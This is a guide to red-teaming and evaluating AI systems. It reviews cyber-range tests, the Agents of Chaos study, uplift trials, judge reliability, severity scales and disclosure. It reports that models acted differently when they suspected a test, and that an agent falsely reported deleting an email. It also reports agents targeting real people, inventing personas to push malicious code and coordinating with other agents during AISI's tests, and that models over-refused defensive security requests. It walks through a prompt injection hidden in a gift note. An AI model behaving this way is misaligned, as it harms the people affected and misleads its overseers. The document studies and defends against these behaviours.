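| Early version | Flaws that later training or new features introduce | Flaws that the developer will repair before release |
| Simulated surroundings | Messy data, faulty connections and the reactions of real people | Success against a target simpler than the real one |
| No defenders | Whether anyone would notice the attack and stop it | The attacker's chance of finishing |
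| One session | Problems that build up, such as stored instructions or growing files | How reliable the system is |

Testing with safeguards on or off can greatly change the results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. A test with safeguards off would miss this improvement, and could make the newer model look more dangerous to the public than it is, because it is also the more capable of the two. The refusal rate alone doesn't show how well safeguards would stop an attack, because attackers can retry refused requests, but a long attack needs many requests to get through.

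### The UK's hardest simulated network

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test that was realistic in some of these ways but not others. The target, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find, and it followed many recommended defensive practices.

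| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April, when another model did.

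AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) lists the conditions that made the task easier. The models' cybersecurity safeguards were off, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended.

In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested the models with their safeguards turned off, which suited a test of capability. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its rating for the most dangerous level of capability, and AISI concluded that the results support this. But the paper makes clear that the results show little about what a member of the public could get the released product to do.

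The lack of defenders is harder to account for. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, it noted that models were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. They therefore had no reason to avoid detection. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert security team to respond, but the completion rate doesn't show how many runs a team would have stopped. The models might also have worked more stealthily if detection had ended the run. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, according to The Decoder. Zero Energy has the stronger security controls but still has no human defenders.

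The setup error weakens the claim that the models can break into a network this secure from the intended starting point, because the extra access made their task easier than the one AISI designed. Such access isn't far-fetched, since real networks contain mistakes too and real intruders often begin with a stolen password. Repeating the runs with the error fixed would show how much it helped the models.

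Despite these problems, the results are fairly strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise this network very reliably when its safeguards are off, nobody is defending and it has that starting access. Twelve successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time if its true success rate were below about 78%. The gap between the old and new models is also convincing, provided all three started with the same access.

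Twelve runs on one network still test only one target. The AI security company Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware, found a smaller difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for the older model to 39% for the newer one, and neither solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The Zero Energy results alone could lead readers to underestimate the older model and overestimate the newer one.

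### Two weeks with working agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested AI agents in surroundings much closer to everyday use. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that MITRE also studied. Each agent ran around the clock on its own isolated virtual machine, with email, access to the chat service Discord, and memory files that it could edit. The agents could run commands and install software. Each had an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it.

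Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents, mostly by writing to them as an outsider would. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Nobody ran the same tests in a chat window, but we can work out roughly what a tester would have seen there.

| Test | What a chat window would probably have shown | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an agent to delete an email containing a secret | A message confirming the deletion | The agent had wiped its own email setup, and the secret was still in the online mailbox |
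| Ask for a Social Security number | A refusal | The agent released the whole email, including the number, bank details and medical information |
| Tell two agents to keep answering each other | A few harmless replies | The conversation lasted at least nine days, and one agent set up a permanent background task |
| Ask an agent to remember every conversation, then send it large files | A promise to remember | The email server stopped working after ten emails of about 10 MB |

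The first case shows most clearly why testers should check the system as well as the agent's replies. The agent reported success, and its owner learned otherwise only by opening the mailbox. A tester could have reproduced the second case by pasting the email into a chat window, but only if they already suspected the problem.

Some attacks depended on events from earlier in the study, which a tester starting a new chat would have had to invent. One agent, Ash, published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and then rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted names from its memory, disclosed more of its files, and finally agreed to leave the server, staying only because its owner stepped in. According to Shapira and colleagues, the pressure worked because Ash really had done something wrong.

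The long test also revealed some good behaviour that a short one might have missed. An agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another, Mira, agreed to it. When the two later compared notes in a shared channel, Doug warned that the researcher was trying the same approach on both of them, and Mira became more cautious.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and they did not estimate how often. Their agents were also less independent than the set-up suggests. People started most actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the researchers upgraded OpenClaw partway through. Some failures may come from an unfinished installation. For instance, Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so when a researcher pressed it to delete one, it wiped its email setup. Better engineering could fix that. The researchers think other weaknesses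 are more fundamental, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell which to obey.

### Measuring how much a model helps people

Many worries about AI are that a model could help someone do something that would otherwise be too hard for them. Attacking the model can show that it gives out dangerous information, but not that a novice could use it. The most direct way to find out is a randomised trial, in which researchers recruit untrained people, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, set them the same task, and compare how many succeed. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

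It is usually better to give the comparison group access to the internet but not to a language model. If the group has no help at all, the trial measures the value of the model plus everything people could have found with a search engine. Keeping the group from using language models is hard, though, now that so many websites have them built in.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks from June to August 2025. Together, the tasks stood in for a workflow used to produce viruses. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed the results without knowing who was in which group.

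| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have helped somewhat or not at all.

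The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A trial would need roughly 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. This one had fewer than 80 per group. An easier task would have made any difference between the groups easier to detect, but it would have been less like the real threat.

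The trial also no longer shows what current models can do, since developers have released much stronger ones. This is a general problem with such trials, because recruiting, training and supervising people in a laboratory takes months, and developers may release a new model before the researchers publish. If a trial did not find an effect in 2025, that is a poor reason to skip the test for a model released in 2026.

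Novices may also get less help from a model than a determined criminal would, since they have less at stake and may not know what to ask. AISI's result raises another difficulty in computer security, because a trial that measures how much a model helps novices leaves out much of the danger if the model can compromise a network without human help.

The shop's scenario assumes that the petty fraudster uses a public chatbot to write emails and alter photographs, but nobody has checked whether this helps. The planners could run a small test in which 100 volunteers write false refund claims, half of them with a chatbot, and compare how many claims from each group a copy of the refund agent approves.

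### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when they involved agents using tools than when they were ordinary chats. This is a problem for planners because tests of agents often have the most at stake.

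Schoen and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can change when it suspects it is being tested, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common, so the training may have worked less well than the figures suggest.

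Two agents, Doug and Mira, also raised the possibility of a test in the 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues. A researcher emailed them, claimed to be their real owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Doug replied that if this was a test of whether it would fall for social engineering, it would not. Mira listed a test from the lab as one possible explanation. Both refused to cooperate, but their way of checking the story was flawed because they asked the Discord account that the email had described as stolen. They also rejected every other form of proof, so an owner who really had lost an account could not have regained control. There is no way to know whether they would have been as careful if they had not suspected a test.

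Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. An agent that treats its surroundings as fictional may do things it would avoid if it expected to affect real people. AISI considered this possibility after agents in one of its evaluations targeted real people and organisations in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes mixed evidence about what the agents thought was real.

Designers can start by removing obvious clues that the system is being tested. At the bank, for example, the chatbot should not be able to read an account name like "test customer A". The invented customers should have ordinary names and irregular spending, and ask a few questions about opening hours. The shop could base its test conversations on real emails, with personal details removed, and mix the attacks with routine requests.

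Planners can also measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. If the model writes out its reasoning, the judges can count how often it mentions a test and compare its behaviour in those runs with the rest. This will miss a model that reacts to the clues without mentioning them. For a stronger check, planners can run the same scenario twice, once with an obvious clue and once without. If the refund agent rejects 95% of false claims when the order number begins with "TEST" and 80% when it doesn't, the planners should distrust the higher figure.

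Developers with access to a model's internals can also suppress the patterns linked to recognising tests. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, according to the model's system card. Outside testers usually can't do this, and nobody can yet prove that a model has failed to recognise a test.

### Cost, safety and repeatability

The most realistic test would use the live system, with real defenders and no restrictions, but it could hurt people. AISI's incident in July illustrates this risk. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges and ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. It had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

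In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

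The test's design contributed to the problem. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It stopped every run within an hour, then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

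Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Planners can often keep most of the realism without an open internet connection by providing the tools in advance or allowing access only to a short list of sites.

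An open test environment can also distort the measurements. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. Those runs were no longer independent, so counting them as independent attempts would give a misleading success rate.

Long tests are also hard to repeat. Each conversation with the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could change their memory files, so nobody could repeat an attack under exactly the same conditions. Planners can partly solve this by saving a copy of the whole system every morning. If an attack works on the ninth day, they can restore that day's copy and try the attack twenty more times. OpenAI says it instead reruns known jailbreaks on each new model, which takes little work and shows whether old fixes still hold.

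Most of the effort in a realistic test goes into building the environment. Zero Energy took five months to prepare, while a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than $200. A realistic environment may also soon become less useful. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, after the models solved it at the first attempt. AISI can still use the network to test weaker models, or add defenders, but it can no longer tell the strongest models apart by whether they get in.

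An organisation can sometimes test a system it already owns instead of building a simulation. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform. Such a test includes the oddities of a working system, and the owner can fix whatever the models find. This approach is better for finding weaknesses than for attempting to cause damage.

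The shop can vary the level of realism from test to test. It could make most of its attempts on a full copy of the system, with the real model, filters and refund rules, but a payment system that moves no money. Two or three copies could run for the fraudster's full two weeks with their memory switched on, while the staff who normally approve large refunds handle the cases as they would at work. Only the attacks that succeed on the copies would need a trial on the live service, from the testers' own accounts and with a low cap on total refunds. If an attack works on a copy but fails on the live service, the planners should find out why before they dismiss it, because an alert employee who was on duty that day may have stopped it.

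## Scoring findings and acting on them

On the third day of testing at the shop, an attack works. A tester hid an instruction to the agent in the gift note of a $140 order, then emailed to say the parcel never came. The payment system recorded a refund, although the courier had delivered the parcel. This is only one result so far, and the agent might have issued the refund without the note.

To find out, the lead restores the copy of the system saved that morning and repeats the order and email 20 times. The agent pays seven times. In another 20 runs, with an ordinary birthday greeting in the note instead of the hidden instruction, it pays once. The hidden instruction therefore seems to matter, but the agent also sometimes pays in response to a plain lie. These are separate findings and may need separate repairs. For each one, the lead records the exact text, the version of the system, the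 number of attempts and the payment log.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The payment log shows whether the agent paid. The scenario about the customer who has lost her job and sees no way out has no equally clear evidence, so people have to judge the agent's replies, and experts may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum, and it was worst for replies about suicide and self-harm.

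Some raters consistently scored higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient engaged. Three people are too few to show how common each view is, but averaging their ratings may produce a score that none of them would defend. The shop could instead keep every rating and review any reply that even one expert considers dangerous.

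Simpler questions can help judges agree. In *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech models, pairs of native speakers rated 250 replies in five languages. Agreement was 0.65 with three categories and 0.78 when the researchers merged "controversial" replies with unsafe ones, though the merged scale no longer separates a debatable reply from a dangerous one. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each test prompt. The shop's judges could ask whether the agent promised money the shop won't pay, and whether it passed the message to a person.

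When an exercise produces thousands of replies, a language model usually judges them, though the evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, a model judge agreed with people on 202 of 210 cases (96%). But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four model judges did little better than chance at recognising successful attacks.

The studies gave their judges very different tasks. *LPS-Bench* had a written criterion for every case and left out the six cases on which its two human judges disagreed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used older automated judges, and people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, which suggests distrusting the flags. The result does not mean that half of all verdicts are wrong,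 because labelling only flagged replies removed most of the easy refusals.

False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts, because the judge can make a mistake on each one. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Using several model judges does not solve the problem, because they can all agree on a wrong label, even though they disagree fairly often. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), each pair of judges gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of samples.

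A better check is for people to read random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies. Suppose a model judge flags 200 of 1,000 replies. People read 50 of the flagged replies and confirm 30 as failures, which suggests 120 real failures among the 200. They also read 100 unflagged replies and find two failures, which suggests another 16 among the 800 unflagged. The best estimate of the failure rate is then 13.6%, rather than the 20% the judge flagged.

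### Rating severity

Severity is separate from frequency. If the shop's agent reveals a woman's hidden address in one of 60 attempts, that is more serious than a rude reply in all 60. Computer security has a standard severity scale for software flaws, CVSS, but AI developers have not yet agreed on one for jailbreaks.

In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It scores four things:

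| What it scores | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes even experts well beyond their existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The total score gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other scores.

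The level also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak would have rated as severe if it let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic had recently disputed the severity of a jailbreak. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of its model Fable 5. The US government then barred foreign nationals and users outside the country from Fable 5 and another model, and Anthropic withdrew both from the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic told officials the jailbreak was fairly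 simple and other models could do the same things. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the findings, thought the government's response was disproportionate. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

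Under the draft, a jailbreak scores zero if it provides only what other public models already provide, which favours Anthropic's side of that argument. This is a reasonable way to measure added risk, but it can make a developer's failure look milder because a competitor's safeguards are weak. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar system in November that grades capability gains, scope and ease of use. Even with an agreed scale, someone has to assign the scores, and the developer has an interest in low ones.

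The shop can rate each attack on a simpler scale, based on how much harm one success does, how easily others could copy it and how many people it could affect. The gift-note attack costs only $140 each time, but anyone could copy it from a forum post, so the planners rate it high.

### Scoring the request and the reply

A reply may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked for. Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, therefore scores the request and the reply separately when it tests for cyber misuse. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain that graders score the request before they read the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. The graders then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what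 the user would still have to supply.

The two scores together give a severity of critical, high or medium. If a model writes a working vulnerability scanner, the finding is medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, so an attacker can't hide a tool by requesting it in harmless-looking pieces.

Scale also counts a model's refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Most people who ask for help with security are defenders, and refusals can leave them without help when they need it. In a separate set of conversations with defenders, Scale Labs found that models outright refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack.

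In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 prompts written by people against six models. A model judge counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for a model with freely downloadable weights. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

The gap is large enough that judging errors probably don't explain all of it. But each prompt was a single message, so the figures don't cover attacks spread over a conversation or carried out by an agent, both of which Scale recommends testing. The violation rate also needs to be read alongside the rate of wrongful refusals, since a model that refused everything would score 0%. Scale has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing, although that doesn't make the figures wrong.

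### Repairing the flaw and testing again

The shop's engineers trace the gift-note attack to two causes. The agent receives customers' notes in the same stream of text as the shop's own instructions, and the refund tool issues every refund the agent requests. The engineers change the payment software so that it rejects a claim of non-delivery if the courier recorded a delivery. They choose this over telling the agent to ignore instructions in notes, because a differently worded note might still work. The change also stops customers who simply lie to the agent that a parcel never arrived. The software passes rejected claims to an employee, because thieves sometimes steal parcels from doorsteps.

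The testers repeat the original attack 20 times and get no refunds. If the agent still paid 35% of the time, 20 attempts in a row would all fail only about once in 5,500 such tests, so the repair almost certainly lowered the attack's success rate. The testers then spend a day trying to get around the repair. They also send 50 honest claims to see whether it has made refunds harder for genuine customers to get.

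The shop reruns the attack and the honest claims as a test whenever its supplier changes the model or its engineers change the agent's tools. The lead withholds a few variants of the attack from the engineers, because a fix that blocks only the known wording would pass a test that uses only that wording.

### What finding nothing shows

If a failure occurs in a share p of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is

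> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in 1% of attempts, testers have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. So if they see no failures in 300 attempts, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no attempts fail, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

| Clean attempts | Failure rate is probably below |
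|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shop's 20 clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Even a 1% rate could mean 200 failures if the shop receives 20,000 refund claims a year.

The calculation assumes that the attempts resemble the use the testers care about, that they are independent, and that the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only half, the limit after 300 attempts with no detected failures is about 2%. If the 300 attempts are really ten rewordings of each of 30 ideas, they may provide closer to the evidence of 30 attempts, which gives a limit of nearly 10%.

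None of this holds against an adversary who searches for a weak spot. Suppose one wording in a million makes the agent pay every time. Testers who try three hundred randomly chosen wordings would almost certainly miss it, and they would correctly report a very low average failure rate. But a fraudster who finds that wording can use it repeatedly, and so can everyone the fraudster tells. Testers can infer little from the average about how hard the wording is to find.

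Skilled attackers do find such weaknesses. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies covering models up to GPT-5, reports that dedicated testers got past the safeguards of every leading model they tried, although this took much more work as safeguards improved. For skilled attackers, reporting the effort required is therefore more useful than reporting a failure rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

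The shop could report that six testers spent ten days on the agent and found no further way to get a false refund. To check whether the testers can find such weaknesses, it could plant one in a copy of the system without telling them. If they miss it, their failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Attack success rates from different exercises are hard to compare if the teams count successes differently. Suppose two shops have refund agents that each have a 5% chance of paying a false claim each time someone sends it. Each shop's testers invent 100 false stories. The first team sends each story once and reports a success rate of about 5%. The second sends each story up to 20 times, counts it as a success if the agent ever pays, and reports a rate of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

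Converting the second team's figure into the first team's requires more information. If the agent always believed five of the stories and never believed the other 95, both teams would report 5%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this problem in published research. One study reported that its new jailbreak succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. But the new method got 392 tries at each request, and the older one got a single try. A method with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

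Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft also sent harmful requests to an older Llama model without any jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Some elaborate attacks may therefore owe much of their success to repetition.

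Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Poorly chosen requests can make a rate meaningless. In one study, the supposedly harmful requests included a question about using adult dating apps. They thought only one of that study's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied.

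Judges can also distort a comparison, even if they are equally accurate on both systems. In an example from the paper, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each, yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%. These numbers fit a judge that makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems:

| Out of 100 replies | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies the judge flags (of 50) | 38 | 45 |
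| Harmless replies the judge flags (of 50) | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors for each system and each attack method. Differences in the testers' instructions can shift the rate too. None of this matters for an exercise that only collects examples of failure, because a real leak is a valid example however many attempts it took.

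The shop can safely compare its own results before and after a repair if it keeps the attacks, the counting method and the judge the same. It shouldn't compare its 35% for the gift-note attack with a figure in another company's brochure.

### What to report and what to withhold

To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know the version tested, the safeguards in place, who the testers were and how many hours they worked, the number of tries per request, how the judges worked and what the exercise left out. In the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, developers shared specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases. In the survey's question bank, the researchers ask planners to justify withholding or delaying any details.

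Some details should stay private. A working attack on an unrepaired system helps attackers, and a model's answer about making a weapon may be dangerous in itself. Instructions can also be sensitive. Feffer and colleagues argue in their later study that nobody can interpret results without the instructions, but note that some researchers withhold theirs to prevent misuse. Writing two versions of the report can resolve most of this conflict.

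| | Public version | Version for those who can fix or check it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Its kind, and how often it worked | The exact text and settings |
| Harmful output | The type of harm and its severity | The output itself, if they need it |
| Instructions | The full text, or a summary and the reason for cuts | The full text |
| Repair | What changed, and the results of the new tests | Technical details and any flaws still open |

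If other products may share the flaw, their owners should hear about it before the public does. A fixed publication date gives everyone a reason to act.

Outsiders who report a flaw can't count on a repair. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of those developers, so even someone with unusually good access gets this response. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. An organisation that commissions an exercise can do better by deciding, before testing begins, who will be responsible for each repair and when it will be due.

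### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They also wrote that public discussion of red teaming did more to calm regulators than to offer a concrete solution. They were criticising public claims by companies and governments, and accepted that companies might be using red teaming effectively in private.

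Red-team exercises have clearly led to system changes, including DALL-E's stronger defences and Dana-Farber's copyright instruction. Supporters can cite these changes as evidence that the exercises are worthwhile, but a change is not necessarily an improvement. Anthropic's 2022 exercise is better evidence because its testers also attacked the new safeguards, though part of the improvement came from the assistant avoiding questions.

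In the Fable 5 case, a finding led to the withdrawal of two models. Fable 5 returned with new guardrails, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic says that it set the model's filters to block more borderline requests than those of earlier models, and that this also stops some harmless work. To judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile, outsiders would need the rates of successful attacks and wrongful refusals before and after the change.

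An exercise that finds nothing leads to no repairs, but it can still affect a decision. The organisation can show this if it wrote down beforehand, as the bank did, what it would do if the testers succeeded.
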